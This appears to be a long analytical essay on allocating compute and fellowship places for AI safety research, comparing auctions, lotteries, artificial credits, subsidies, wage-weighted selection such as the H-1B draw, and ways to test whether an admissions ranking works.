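Che and colleagues want the good to reach whoever values it most. *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources* (Condorelli, 2013) studies a provider with a different aim, such as saving the most lives. The provider can't observe how well each award would serve that aim, but it may know how the expected benefit changes with the size of the bid. When bidders look alike in advance, the best allocation rule depends on that relationship.

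| Expected value as bids rise | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Auction |
| Falls throughout | Lottery with no resale |
| Rises, then falls | Auction with a maximum bid, and a lottery among those who reach it |
| Falls, then rises | Auction with a minimum bid, and a free lottery among the other applicants for anything left over |

When expected value falls as bids rise across the whole range, the provider would like to favour low bidders, but then everyone would bid low. Its best option is therefore to ignore the bids.

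These results assume identical goods, one per person, and a provider that doesn't care about revenue. If the provider can see relevant differences between bidders, it should consider them along with the bids. A centre that sold compute could therefore favour bids from projects that reviewers had scored highly.

For safety research, the third row of the table seems plausible. The lowest bids might come from people without serious plans, somewhat higher ones from academics and non-profits, and the highest from companies planning commercial uses. If so, a centre should charge a below-market price and draw lots among those willing to pay it. If only safety researchers can bid, expected value may rise with the bid across the whole range, and an ordinary auction would be better.

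Condorelli and Che et al. disagree about resale because they assume different aims. If a winner sells compute to a company that will pay more, the company probably gets more value from it, which Che et al. count as a gain. But the sale may defeat the purpose of the award if the centre wants to support safety research.

### American radio licences

The United States has assigned radio licences by hearing, by lottery and by auction. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) originally held hearings at which rival applicants each argued that they would serve the public best. The hearings could take years. The FCC then used lotteries, from 1981 to 1993 according to Budish, Che and colleagues (2013).

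Lotteries were faster than hearings, but winners could sell their licences, so people with no intention of running a telephone network had good reason to enter. The FCC received hundreds of thousands of applications for mobile-phone licences. One group won the licence for Cape Cod, in Massachusetts, and sold it to a telephone company for about $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, which Shneidman and colleagues say happened because the lotteries were inefficient and auctions could raise money for the government.

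The FCC switched from a lottery with resale to an auction, although Che and colleagues rank the lottery higher. The main reason to prefer the lottery is that buyers may have tight budgets, but this was less of a problem for large telephone companies, which could borrow against future profits. Resale was also slower and more expensive than in the model, because a company that wanted a national network had to buy licences from many scattered winners. And the profit from resale went to the winners instead of the public.

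Condorelli notes that established companies may bid high in auctions to keep competitors out, and that spectrum auctions often favour new entrants for this reason. A large AI company could also bid high to keep competitors from getting scarce compute.

### Credits that buy only compute

A provider can stop differences in wealth from affecting access by issuing artificial money that users can spend only on its machines. *A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) describes an early example, an auction in which the price of computer time rose and fell with demand. The auction gave more important projects better access, so users did not compete as equals. It also avoided the swings in use that often accompanied monthly allowances.

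Such schemes didn't last. Shneidman and colleagues explain that early users mostly cooperated and a single organisation usually ran the machine, so pricing seemed too complicated for what it achieved. They also describe how artificial money goes wrong. Heavy users run out of credits, others hoard them or leave with them, and prices rise as new users join with fresh credits.

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's trial of a larger internal market. Google gave engineering teams budget dollars to buy and sell long-term rights to processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters. About 100 bidders competed for about 100 kinds of resource. The trial is much older than the paper's online publication, as the paper's latest reference is from 2008.

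Each team listed the bundles of resources it would accept and the most it would pay. Google set higher starting prices in crowded clusters. Under one of its formulas, the starting price was 1.65 times cost in a full cluster and 0.61 times cost in an empty one. A program then raised the price of any resource in short supply until demand no longer exceeded supply, and every winner paid the same price per unit.

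Over six auctions, most bids were for space in less crowded clusters and most offers to sell came from crowded ones, as Google had hoped. Some teams paid much more to stay where they were, probably because moving their software would have cost them even more. Google's managers could not easily have identified those teams. As teams learned the market, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.1% over three auctions. But some teams began trading for profit, and Google redesigned its budgeting partly to discourage hoarding.

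The trial suggests that a price can move users away from crowded machines. It doesn't show that the winning projects were more valuable, because Stokely and colleagues measured prices and usage, not results. A team's purchases also depended on its budget, which someone at Google set.

### Equal credits and strength of preference

*The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) describes a market for indivisible goods that a provider doesn't want to sell for money. Everyone receives artificial money and uses it to buy chances of getting each good. Prices adjust until the chances sold for each good add up to the number available, and a lottery then determines who gets what. In practice, people report how much they value each option and a computer buys for them.

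Suppose Grace and Hugo each need one of two time slots on a cluster. Grace has a deadline, so the early slot is worth 100 to her and the late slot only 10. The early slot is also worth 100 to Hugo, but the late slot is worth 80. Grace and Hugo each have 100 credits.

Both want the early slot, so its price rises to 200 credits and the late slot is free. Each can afford a 50% chance of the early slot, so the result is a coin toss that gives Grace 55 on average and Hugo 90, for a total of 145. If Grace always got the early slot, the total would be 180. With real money and equal wealth, Grace would outbid Hugo, because he would pay at most 20 extra for the early slot. But credits are worthless to Hugo outside this market, so he spends them all on a slight improvement.

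Credits can work better when there are more options. Suppose Iris joins with the same needs as Grace, and a third slot is added that is too late to be useful to anyone. These values come from one of Hylland and Zeckhauser's examples. If the three choose in random order, Grace and Iris get an average value of 36.7 each, and Hugo gets 60.

If each person has 100 credits, the price of the early slot settles at 200 credits, the late slot at 100, and the useless slot at zero. Hugo buys the late slot outright. Grace and Iris each buy a 50% chance of the early slot and otherwise get the useless one. Grace and Iris average 50 each and Hugo gets 80, so all three do better than under the random order.

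Each person does best by reporting honestly if there are enough people that no single report moves the prices much. With only three people, someone could probably gain by exaggerating. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to users with different priorities and reaches a similar conclusion about honest reporting in large markets.

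Hylland and Zeckhauser's method counts only benefits to users, so it doesn't solve the main problem with pricing safety research. Equal credits also can't show which researcher has better projects, because someone with ten excellent ideas gets the same budget as someone with ten poor ones. Suppose half of the variation in job value is between researchers and half is among each researcher's own jobs. Even if researchers' spending ranked their own jobs perfectly, its correlation with value across all jobs would be only 0.71.

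A centre could give more credits to groups whose projects score well in expert review. Each group would then decide which of its jobs mattered most. Letting people save credits would help someone like Hugo, who could keep his for a month when he has a deadline too, but it would also make hoarding possible.

### GPU rental prices in 2026

GPU rental prices have risen sharply in 2026. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). On November 28, Nvidia's newer B200 had an implied price of $9.52 and its B300 had one of $10.85 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Implied prices may differ from what customers pay.

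The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The data company Silicon Data recorded a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, according to a Russian news report, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Most of the increase may have come in the autumn, or the two companies may track different kinds of contract.

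GPU prices have risen partly because of demand for AI and partly because memory chips are scarce. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* cites a forecast that memory will stay scarce through 2027. It reports that large technology companies can secure supplies through long-term agreements, while smaller buyers have less bargaining power. A small safety group may therefore pay more for an hour of GPU time than a large company does, even if its work is more valuable.

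### Compute budgets for fellows

MATS and Anthropic give their fellows money for compute, so each fellow faces market prices but doesn't compete with the others for an award. MATS provided $8,000 a month in autumn 2026. That buys about 2,900 H100-hours at $2.74 an hour, enough to run four H100s continuously, or little more than one B200 at $9.52 an hour. Anthropic provides roughly $15,000 a month, which would keep seven or eight H100s running.

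A fixed dollar budget buys fewer GPU-hours as GPU rental prices rise. A 35% increase means 26% fewer hours for the same money. A programme could promise GPU-hours instead, but it would then have to cover any price rise itself or buy capacity in advance.

Equal compute budgets can waste little even when some fellows use compute better than others. Suppose results rise with the square root of compute, and one fellow produces three times as much as another with the same amount. An equal split then produces 89% of what the best split would. If the second fellow needs no compute, the figure drops to 71%. This could easily happen at MATS, whose autumn round added a track for people founding organisations, who may need none. The programme could recover most of the loss by asking fellows to return what they don't need and giving it to others.

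It could also let fellows keep unspent money as pay, which would make them careful with compute. But most of the benefit of their research goes to other people, so some would skip experiments that were well worth running.

### Subsidies for public compute

A subsidy can correct for benefits that the researcher doesn't receive. Suppose a researcher captures a share κ of the project's value *V*, the compute costs *P*, and a public centre pays a share *s* of that cost. The researcher will go ahead if

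κ*V* > (1 − *s*)*P*.

A project is worth running if its value to the world, *V*, exceeds the price of its compute, *P*. A researcher who captures a share κ of that value makes the right decision when the subsidy covers a share *s* = 1 − κ of the price. Suppose the researcher captures 10% of the value. At $2.74 an hour, 1,000 H100-hours cost $2,740. Without a subsidy, the researcher would pay for them only if the project were worth more than $27,400 to the world. With a 90% subsidy, the researcher pays $274 and goes ahead whenever the project is worth more than $2,740.

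A company that captures the full value of its work should not get the same subsidy, because it would then run projects worth only $274. A centre therefore has to decide who qualifies, which brings back some of the review that pricing was meant to avoid. At a centre that now charges nothing, even a small charge would discourage the least useful requests, but it would also exclude students with no budget unless the centre gave them credits.

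Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) note in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* that prices below the market level sacrifice some value but can make access more equal. The loss depends partly on resale. At $2.74 an hour, a public award of 10,000 H100-hours is worth $27,400. If winners could sell the hours to anyone, people without projects would apply, and companies would end up with much of the compute. A centre could avoid most of this by allowing trades only between approved projects, so that groups could still pass on spare hours. It would still have to watch for groups that requested extra hours to sell.

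### Why research places are harder to sell

A GPU works equally well for anyone who rents it, but the value of a mentor's time depends on who receives it. The mentor also has to want to work with that person. This rules out a simple auction and limits Hylland and Zeckhauser's method, which assumes that only the people being assigned have preferences.

Newcomers may not know how much they would gain from a place, and they can rarely borrow to pay for one. Che and colleagues point out that lenders find it hard to predict whether someone will develop valuable skills, and can't repossess the skills if the borrower doesn't pay. Mentors agree to supervise a particular person, so a fellow can't sensibly sell a place, and resale can't correct a bad allocation.

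The people who could outbid everyone else may also need a place the least. Like Ada, they often have other offers, or they can afford to do unpaid research for a few months. The value a place adds may therefore be negatively correlated with budget. By the earlier calculation, if budgets vary twice as much as value, a correlation of −0.5 is enough to make bids useless as a guide to value.

A high price for compute pays for more machines, although they may take time to arrive. Fees from fellows could raise mentors' pay, but they couldn't quickly increase the number of experienced researchers. Fees would also weaken the credential, because employers couldn't tell whether a fellow got in through ability or money. MATS instead pays its fellows a stipend, so people who can't afford ten weeks without income can take part.

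## Ranking by wage

Few newcomers can pay for a research place, but employers may be willing to pay them, so a programme can rank applicants by the wages they are offered. A company that offers someone $200,000 a year has usually read their work, interviewed them and checked their references, and the offer reflects what it learned. The programme benefits from those checks without repeating them.

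### Why an offer carries information

An employer can praise a candidate for nothing, but a high salary costs money every month. Suppose a government hands out work visas in a draw that gives better-paid workers more entries, and a worker's chance is proportional to their entries. Beyond the current salary, the worker is worth *S* to the employer over the life of the visa. Extra pay totalling *w* would move them from *k* entries to *k* + 1. The employer pays it only if the worker gets the visa, so it gains from the higher offer if

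(*k* + 1)(*S* − *w*) > *kS*, or *S* > (*k* + 1)*w*.

At $20,000 a year for three years, *w* is $60,000. Going from one entry to two then makes sense only if the worker is worth more than $120,000 beyond their pay, and going from three to four only above $240,000. An employer that only wants cheap labour won't make the higher offer. The extra money goes to the worker, so it isn't wasted as time spent in a queue is.

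The wage offer still measures only what the worker is worth to that employer, and a small budget can keep it low, just as it can with a bid for compute.

### From a lottery to weighted entries

The H-1B visa is the largest current test of the idea. It lets American employers temporarily hire foreign workers, mostly for jobs that need at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B workers a year, plus 20,000 with advanced degrees from American universities. Demand has exceeded this cap for more than a decade, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) used to pick the winners at random.

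Under the old lottery, several employers could register the same person, which raised that person's odds of selection. WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics* shows that 54% of eligible registrations for fiscal year 2024 were for people with more than one registration. In February 2024 USCIS began counting each person once, and the share fell to 10% in the next draw and 2% in the one after.

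In January 2021, the government first tried to replace the lottery with a strict ranking by wage level, which would have left the lowest-paid workers little or no chance. A federal court vacated that rule in September 2021 because the government had issued it improperly, so it did not have to decide whether ranking by wage was lawful.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) keeps the draw but weights it by wage level, as defined by a federal survey. A worker gets one entry at Level I, two at Level II, three at Level III and four at Level IV. The rule took effect on February 27, 2026. The National Law Review reports the department's projected odds.

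| Wage level | Entries | Old lottery | Weighted draw | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 29.59% | 15.29% | −48% |
| II | 2 | 29.59% | 30.58% | +3% |
| III | 3 | 29.59% | 45.87% | +55% |
| IV | 4 | 29.59% | 61.16% | +107% |

These odds imply an average of about 1.9 entries per person, so most workers in the draw must be at the two lowest levels. Level II workers are barely affected. Level I workers lose the most, and one commenter on the proposal, citing the department's data, estimated that Level I petitions would fall by 10,099 a year.

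No one had sued over the rule by March 10, 2026. Biz Legal Services' *No Lawsuits Filed Against Weighted H-1B Lottery* (2026), citing Forbes, attributes this mainly to fear of government retaliation. A challenger could still argue that immigration law requires a random draw. USCIS ran the first weighted draw and announced on March 31 that it had selected enough people to fill the cap (*FY 2027 H-1B Initial Registration Selection Process Completed*, 2026).

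### Wage level and dollar wage

A person's wage level depends on how their salary compares with what others earn in the same occupation and area, so a well-paid person can still have a low one. The thresholds in this example are invented.

| | Jonas | Kira |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Software developer in an expensive city | Graphic designer in a small city |
| Salary | $150,000 | $85,000 |
| Level I starts at | $120,000 | $45,000 |
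| Level II starts at | $155,000 | $58,000 |
| Level III starts at | $190,000 | $71,000 |
| Level IV starts at | $225,000 | $84,000 |
| Entries in the draw | 1 | 4 |

Jonas would come first in a ranking by dollars. In the weighted draw, Kira has up to four times his chance.

The Department of Homeland Security defends the levels by arguing that they already allow for differences between occupations and regions. A family doctor's chances, for instance, depend mostly on how their pay compares with that of other family doctors, so a surgeon's higher salary doesn't count against them. This is a reasonable defence if the government wants skilled people in every occupation. If it wants the workers whom employers value most, the levels ignore much of the useful information in salaries, including that Jonas's employer is offering $65,000 a year more than Kira's.

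Within an occupation, pay also tends to rise with seniority, so a high wage level may partly reflect how long someone has been working. Years of experience had a validity of only 0.07 for predicting job performance in the personnel research by Sackett and colleagues. A brilliant graduate at Level I may well do better work than an ordinary colleague with fifteen years in the job.

A safety programme that ranked applicants by wage would face the same choice. Ranking by dollar pay would favour machine-learning engineers over policy researchers, regardless of how good they were. A programme with separate tracks for the two would do better to compare each applicant's pay with that of others in the same field.

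### Inflated offers

Wage levels also give employers ways to gain entries without paying more. Clark Hill's *FY2027 H-1B Cap Preparation Following Recent H-1B Program Updates* gives the example of a mechanical engineer on $160,000, who gets four entries for a job in Austin, Texas. If the job also includes work in Santa Clara, California, where pay is higher, the engineer gets only three entries for the same salary, because USCIS uses the lowest level among the work sites. An employer could gain a third more entries by registering the job in Austin alone and moving the engineer after the draw. It could also describe the job as a lower-paid occupation, in which the same salary would reach a higher level.

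USCIS tries to prevent this by comparing the registration with the petition that the employer files after winning the lottery. According to Duane Morris' *FY 2027 H-1B Lottery* (2026), USCIS can refuse or revoke the petition if it finds that the employer inflated the wage level or chose the location to improve its odds. Even an honest relocation can arouse suspicion if it lowers the wage level. The petition form also has new questions about the job's requirements, and SHRM's *USCIS Completes H-1B Lottery* quotes a specialist who thinks officials may use the answers to check whether the wage level fits the job.

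A fellowship has no such powers. It could ask applicants for an offer letter, but a friendly start-up could write one that neither side meant to honour. A past salary is harder to fake because applicants can prove it with payslips or tax records, though students have none to show.

### How much a weighted draw gains

Suppose that the four wage levels are equally common and that a programme selects a small share of applicants. If each applicant gets one entry at Level I, two at Level II, three at Level III and four at Level IV, about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the winners come from those levels respectively. The winners' average level is 3.0, compared with 2.5 in the pool. The levels have a standard deviation of 1.12, so the winners average 0.5/1.12, or 0.45, standard deviations above the pool. If wage level correlates with value at 0.3, the weighted draw gains 0.13σ in value per place over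 an unweighted lottery.

The table compares this with stricter rules at the selection rate of the MATS summer 2026 round, again with a validity of 0.3.

| Rule | Winners' average level | Gain over a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 2.5 | 0 |
| Weighted draw, 1 to 4 entries | 3.0 | 0.13σ |
| Random draw among Level IV only | 4.0 | 0.40σ |
| Strict ranking on exact pay | – | 0.60σ |

The weighted draw gets less than a quarter of the gain from strict ranking. More than half of the shortfall comes from the mild weights, since taking only Level IV workers would gain 0.40σ. The rest comes from sorting everyone into four groups, which treats a salary just over the Level IV threshold the same as one twice as high. But the weighted draw gives a talented beginner some chance, which was the department's reason for not repeating the strict ranking of 2021.

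The weights matter even less when a large share of people win, because a person with four entries can still get only one visa. If each entry has a chance *q* of coming up, a person with *k* entries wins with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, which is less than *k* times *q* when *k* is above 1. At a *q* of 15.29%, four entries give a chance of about 49%, but the department projected 61% because it multiplied *q* by four. The true odds for the four levels should therefore be closer together than the department projected.

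### The first results

The law firm Fragomen has collected the few figures USCIS has published from the first weighted draw. Eligible registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600. People with advanced degrees from American universities made up 71.5% of those selected, up from 57% a year earlier. Of the selected registrations, 17.7% were at Level I, but USCIS gave no earlier figure for that level. It also hasn't published the selection rate.

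If USCIS selected about as many registrations as the 120,141 it took the year before, it selected 57% of those submitted. At that rate, in the stylised pool with four equally common wage levels, the chances of selection would be about 31%, 52%, 67% and 77% for Levels I to IV. Level IV workers would have only two and a half times the chance of Level I workers, and the gain over a lottery would shrink to 0.09σ.

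A separate policy may also explain much of the change in who won. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, which mostly affected workers applying from abroad. Financial Express' *H-1B $100,000 fee hits TCS, Infosys as consular petitions fall 91%* reports that petitions for these workers fell by 91.2% over the next eight months from the same period a year earlier. Infosys, an Indian outsourcing company that had hired 89% of its new H-1B workers from abroad, cut its registrations from 8,886 to 759. Amazon Web Services, which had hired only 12% from abroad, cut its from 1,236 to 892. With fewer workers from abroad in the pool, graduates of American universities would have won a larger share even in an unweighted lottery.

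The fee can't easily explain the whole fall in registrations, since the thirty firms that Financial Express lists account for only about 30% of it. An immigration lawyer in Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring* also attributes the fall partly to the spread of AI tools and to the weighted draw, which gives employers less reason to register low-paid workers. Separating these causes would require USCIS to publish the wage levels of all registrants, both before and after the change.

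Courts have since blocked the payment. Reuters' *Second judge blocks Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B worker visas* (2026) reports rulings against it in June and September. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a permanent fee of $103,265 on every petition under the cap. Spread over three years, that would be about $34,400 a year, or 40% of Kira's salary and 23% of Jonas's. A flat fee therefore favours people with high dollar wages, and it could undo much of the advantage the weighted draw gives someone like Kira.

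### Evidence from the old lottery

In a 2022 paper, Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen used the visa lotteries of fiscal years 2006 and 2007 to compare firms that won visas with similar firms that lost. They found no clear effect on patents and at most a moderate rise in total employment, because the new workers partly replaced others. They also found some evidence that winning firms paid lower average wages and earned higher profits. This gives some support to advocates of wage ranking, who argue that many employers use the visa to save on pay.

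Other studies found larger benefits. Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner reported, also in 2022, that start-ups which won a larger share of their visa applications were more likely to raise further funding and go public. In 2024 Parag Mahajan and colleagues studied the 2007 lottery and found that winning firms grew more and were more likely to survive, without employing fewer American-born graduates overall. The effects were stronger at small firms, highly productive firms and firms with highly skilled staff.

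Wage ranking could put small firms at a disadvantage. Start-ups often pay partly in shares, which don't count towards the wage level. One commenter's analysis, summarised by the Department of Homeland Security, found that small businesses file a disproportionate number of their petitions at Levels I and II and would therefore lose visas. If small firms also gain the most from each visa, the weights could move visas away from where they do the most good. But none of these studies compared the effects of hiring Level I and Level IV workers, so they can't show how well the wage level measures the benefit of a visa.

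### Exempt employers

Much safety research in the United States takes place at organisations exempt from the H-1B cap. Universities, their affiliated non-profits, and non-profit or government research organisations can get H-1B visas for staff without entering the draw. When commenters warned that the new rule would hurt research laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security replied that many were exempt. USCIS approved over 49,000 exempt petitions in fiscal year 2025, about 25,000 of them for new employment.

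That reply covers a safety team at a university and probably a non-profit institute that mainly does research. It doesn't cover AI companies or safety start-ups. A non-profit that mainly trains people or campaigns for new laws may have trouble qualifying. An exempt researcher who moves to a company would normally have to enter the draw then, because their earlier visa didn't count towards the cap.

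The exemption from the draw didn't protect universities from the $100,000 payment. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump’s $100K fee for H-1B visas struck down* quotes an immigration lawyer saying that small colleges couldn't afford it and large ones didn't want to pay it. USCIS had received only 85 payments from all employers by mid-February 2026. The proposed permanent fee would spare employers exempt from the draw, according to USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee*.

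The weights could make a large difference for a safety start-up. Suppose it wants to hire a new graduate at Level I, and a large AI company wants an experienced engineer at Level IV. At the department's projected odds, the graduate has a 39% chance of winning at least once in three yearly draws, and the engineer has a 94% chance.

The department replies that employers in this position can offer more. The weight depends on the salary, whatever the worker's experience, so an employer can pay a promising graduate at a higher level. A donor who thinks a researcher is exceptional could likewise fund a larger salary, which would reveal the donor's judgement just as a company's offer reveals the company's. This reply is somewhat convincing for a well-funded organisation, but less so for one with fixed pay scales. One commenter raised this problem for public schools, and the department replied that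 schools unable to pay more might find workers outside the H-1B programme.

### Pay inside safety research

MATS pays every fellow in a round the same stipend, so its applicants cannot be ranked by what the programme would pay them. Salaries in academic and non-profit research often follow a scale based on job title and length of service, so two researchers whose work differs greatly in value may earn nearly the same.

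Pay differences between sectors can then outweigh those between people in the same sector. Suppose that pay correlates with value at 0.3 among researchers in the same sector, but three-quarters of the variation in pay across the field comes from companies paying more than universities and non-profits. If the average value of the work is the same in each sector, the correlation across the whole field is 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. At MATS's selection rate, the gain over a lottery falls from 0.60σ to 0.30σ. A programme could recover some of the loss by comparing people only within their own sector. The H-1B levels don't do this, so a company and a non-profit that isn't exempt face the same thresholds for the same job in the same city.

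Early-career pay is even less informative, because an employer knows little about new graduates and tends to offer them all similar pay. Wages become a better guide as the employer sees people's work and competitors try to hire them, but by then those people are less likely to need a fellowship.

### What an outside wage measures

A fellowship could rank applicants by what they earn, or could earn, elsewhere. This outside wage partly reflects ability, but also what the person would do without the place. The value of giving someone a place is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), where *Y*(1) is the worth of their research with the place and *Y*(0) is its worth without it. Applicants with a high outside wage may have high values of both *Y*(1) and *Y*(0).

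Suppose *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are equally spread out across applicants and correlate at 0.8, since good researchers do well either way. If the outside wage correlates at *r*₁ with *Y*(1) and at *r*₀ with *Y*(0), its validity is

ρ = (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/√(2 − 2 × 0.8).

| *r*₁ | *r*₀ | Validity of outside wage | Gain over a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32σ |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.16 | −0.32σ |

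The outside wage predicts the quality of a fellow's research equally well in all three rows. But a small change in how well it predicts what the fellow would have done anyway is enough to make ranking by wage worse than a lottery.

How much a salary offer should count in an applicant's favour therefore depends on who made it. Someone offered $300,000 to join an AI company's safety team will probably do safety research even without a fellowship. Someone offered the same salary by a trading firm might do none without a fellowship, so the offer is a better reason to admit them. A programme can ask applicants what they will do if it rejects them, although they will soon learn which answer improves their chances.

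Someone who leaves a well-paid job also shows commitment. An engineer on $300,000 who takes a ten-week fellowship at $5,000 a month gives up about $46,000, which a person with only a passing interest is unlikely to do. But savings make this sacrifice much easier, and students with no salary can't show commitment this way, however committed they are.

Reviewers' scores have many of the same faults as wage ranking. Panels also favour experienced people, reward those who would succeed anyway and struggle to judge newcomers, and they take far more time. Reading a salary takes almost no time, so even at a validity of 0.15 wage ranking would gain slightly more than a review with a validity of 0.3, after subtracting the 0.35σ per place that the review uses up. That advantage disappears if the people with high outside wages are mostly those who already have good safety jobs waiting for them.

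## Testing whether a ranking works

Most of the comparisons so far have assumed a validity of 0.3. A programme can estimate the validity of its own ranking, but the people it normally admits are poor evidence because their scores cover only part of the range (range restriction). For better evidence, it can admit some applicants at random, compare applicants on either side of its cut-off, or track what rejected applicants do next.

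### Admitting a random slice

A programme can rank applicants as usual but fill a few places by lottery among everyone eligible. The lottery winners' scores vary about as much as the whole pool's, so the correlation between their scores and their later results estimates how well the score predicts results across all eligible applicants.

In 1943 the US Army Air Forces ran a similar experiment, sending 1,143 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores on its aptitude tests. Some officers objected that the tests already seemed to work and that such research should wait for peacetime. The men's orders didn't identify them as part of an experiment, so the flying schools gave them no special treatment. Only 23% graduated. Each man had a combined test score from 1 to 9. Of the 199 men who scored 7 or more, 113 graduated, compared with 16 of the 442 who scored 3 or less. The correlation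 between score and graduation was 0.66. Few tests for research places are likely to do as well, because flying schools have a clear standard for failure and several of the Army's tests involved skills close to flying.

A programme can test a single score without a draw if it collects the score but ignores it when choosing people. Huitema and Stein (1993), in *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range*, studied a psychology department that admitted doctoral students without regard to their scores on the GRE, a standard American admissions test. Scores were as spread out among the 138 students who enrolled as among the 204 applicants. The correlations between GRE scores and academic performance ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, well above the usual figures. The study covered only one small department, but a fellowship could easily use the same method to test a coding test.

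Both methods measure how well people do with a place, *Y*(1). A score could predict *Y*(1) accurately and still rank people like Ada highly, even though they would have done nearly as well without a place.

### How many random places

To have an 80% chance of detecting a validity of ρ at the usual 5% significance level, a programme needs about

*n* = 3 + (2.80/artanh ρ)²

random admissions, where artanh ρ is ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). For a validity of 0.3 that is 85 people, or about seven cohorts if 12 of MATS's 126 places go to the draw each time.

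A programme can learn faster whether its ranking works by comparing the average results of its random and ranked fellows. The 114 ranked fellows in each cohort would score, on average, 2.05 standard deviations above the pool's mean. At a validity of 0.3, their work should be worth 0.61σ more on average than the random fellows' work, a difference large enough to detect quickly.

| True validity | Random places needed, using correlation alone | Cohorts | Random places needed, comparing with ranked fellows | Cohorts |
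|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 7 | 23 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 16 | 52 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 783 | 65 | 206 | 17 |

The faster comparison tests the ranking as a whole, so the programme still needs the larger sample to find out whether references or work tests are weighted appropriately.

It is also easier to detect that a ranking has some validity than to measure how much. If the correlation among 85 randomly selected fellows is 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.48. The ranking then almost certainly selects better than a lottery, but its validity could still be below 0.17, the break-even point when each application uses resources worth 0.02σ.

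### What the experiment costs

The random fellows displace the lowest-ranked people who would otherwise get in, whose scores are about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Each random place therefore reduces the expected gain from ranking by 1.6ρσ, or 0.48σ at a validity of 0.3. Over seven cohorts, 84 random places reduce it by about 40σ, roughly half of what ranking gains in a single cohort. If the results helped the programme raise its validity from 0.3 to 0.4, it would gain about 25σ per cohort and make up the loss within two cohorts. If the ranking turns out to be worthless, the random places cause no loss.

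Drawing random places only from the top half of applicants raises the total loss from 41σ to 54σ. The loss per random place falls to 0.24σ, but the narrower range of scores shrinks a correlation of 0.3 to about 0.19, so the programme needs about 224 random places instead of 85.

A computing centre that grants 31% of requests loses less from the experiment, because its cut-off is only half a standard deviation above the mean. At a validity of 0.3, it loses 0.15σ with each random award.

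### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

Someone ranked 126th is probably much like someone ranked 127th, but only one gets a place. A *regression discontinuity* study looks for a sudden jump in later results at the cut-off and attributes it to the place. This estimates *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), the value the place adds, only for borderline applicants. It can't show whether people at the top of the list gain more than people near the cut-off, so it doesn't test the ranking.

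Comparing borderline applicants from two cohorts with different cut-offs could in principle test whether a ranking works. But if one cohort admits 10% of applicants and the other 5.7%, a ranking with a validity of 0.3 implies a difference of only 0.09σ between their borderline applicants, which would be very hard to detect.

Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, applied the method to NIH applications from 1980 to 2000. The NIH mostly funds by score but makes exceptions, so they had to account for applicants whose funding decision didn't match their side of the line. In effect, such a study divides the jump in results at the line by the jump in the chance of funding. If crossing the line raises that chance by 50 percentage points and adds half a paper on average, each grant adds one paper.

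They found that a fellowship for researchers who had just finished their training raised publications over the next five years from 4.6 to about 5.3. They report this as an increase of roughly 20%, although the rounded figures imply about 15%. A standard research grant, worth $1.7 million on average, added about one paper to a baseline of 14, or 7%. The cut-off estimate for research grants was imprecise, but close to that from a simpler comparison that adjusted for applicants' records and scores.

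Research grants may add so little because applicants who are turned down find money elsewhere. Papers by unsuccessful applicants were just as likely as those by successful ones to acknowledge at least one funder. The 7% therefore measures the benefit of this grant over the next best option, and having no funding at all could do much more harm. Newcomers to AI safety probably have fewer alternatives than established biomedical researchers, so the fellowship result is the better guide here.

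Early-career awards don't always help, though. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) studied a Dutch grant whose funder funded applicants in ranked order until the money ran out. It found no significant effect on publications, citations or the chance of leaving academia.

MATS could run a study of this kind with its waiting list, which had 63 people in summer 2026. Comparing them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers would reliably detect an effect of half a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about six cohorts of that size. Each stream ranks its own applicants, so the study would have to combine results from many cut-offs, each with few applicants near it. The comparison would also be less clear if some people later got in from the waiting list.

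### Following rejected applicants

Rejected applicants show how people do without a place, *Y*(0). If many low scorers go on to do excellent work, the ranking underrated their ability. If a rejected high scorer does well, the score was right about their ability, but they may not have needed the place.

The programme can use this evidence, together with a random slice, to test whether a score predicts added value. At each score level, it compares people who won a place in the draw with those who didn't get one. If the gap between the two groups widens as scores rise, people with higher scores gain more from a place.

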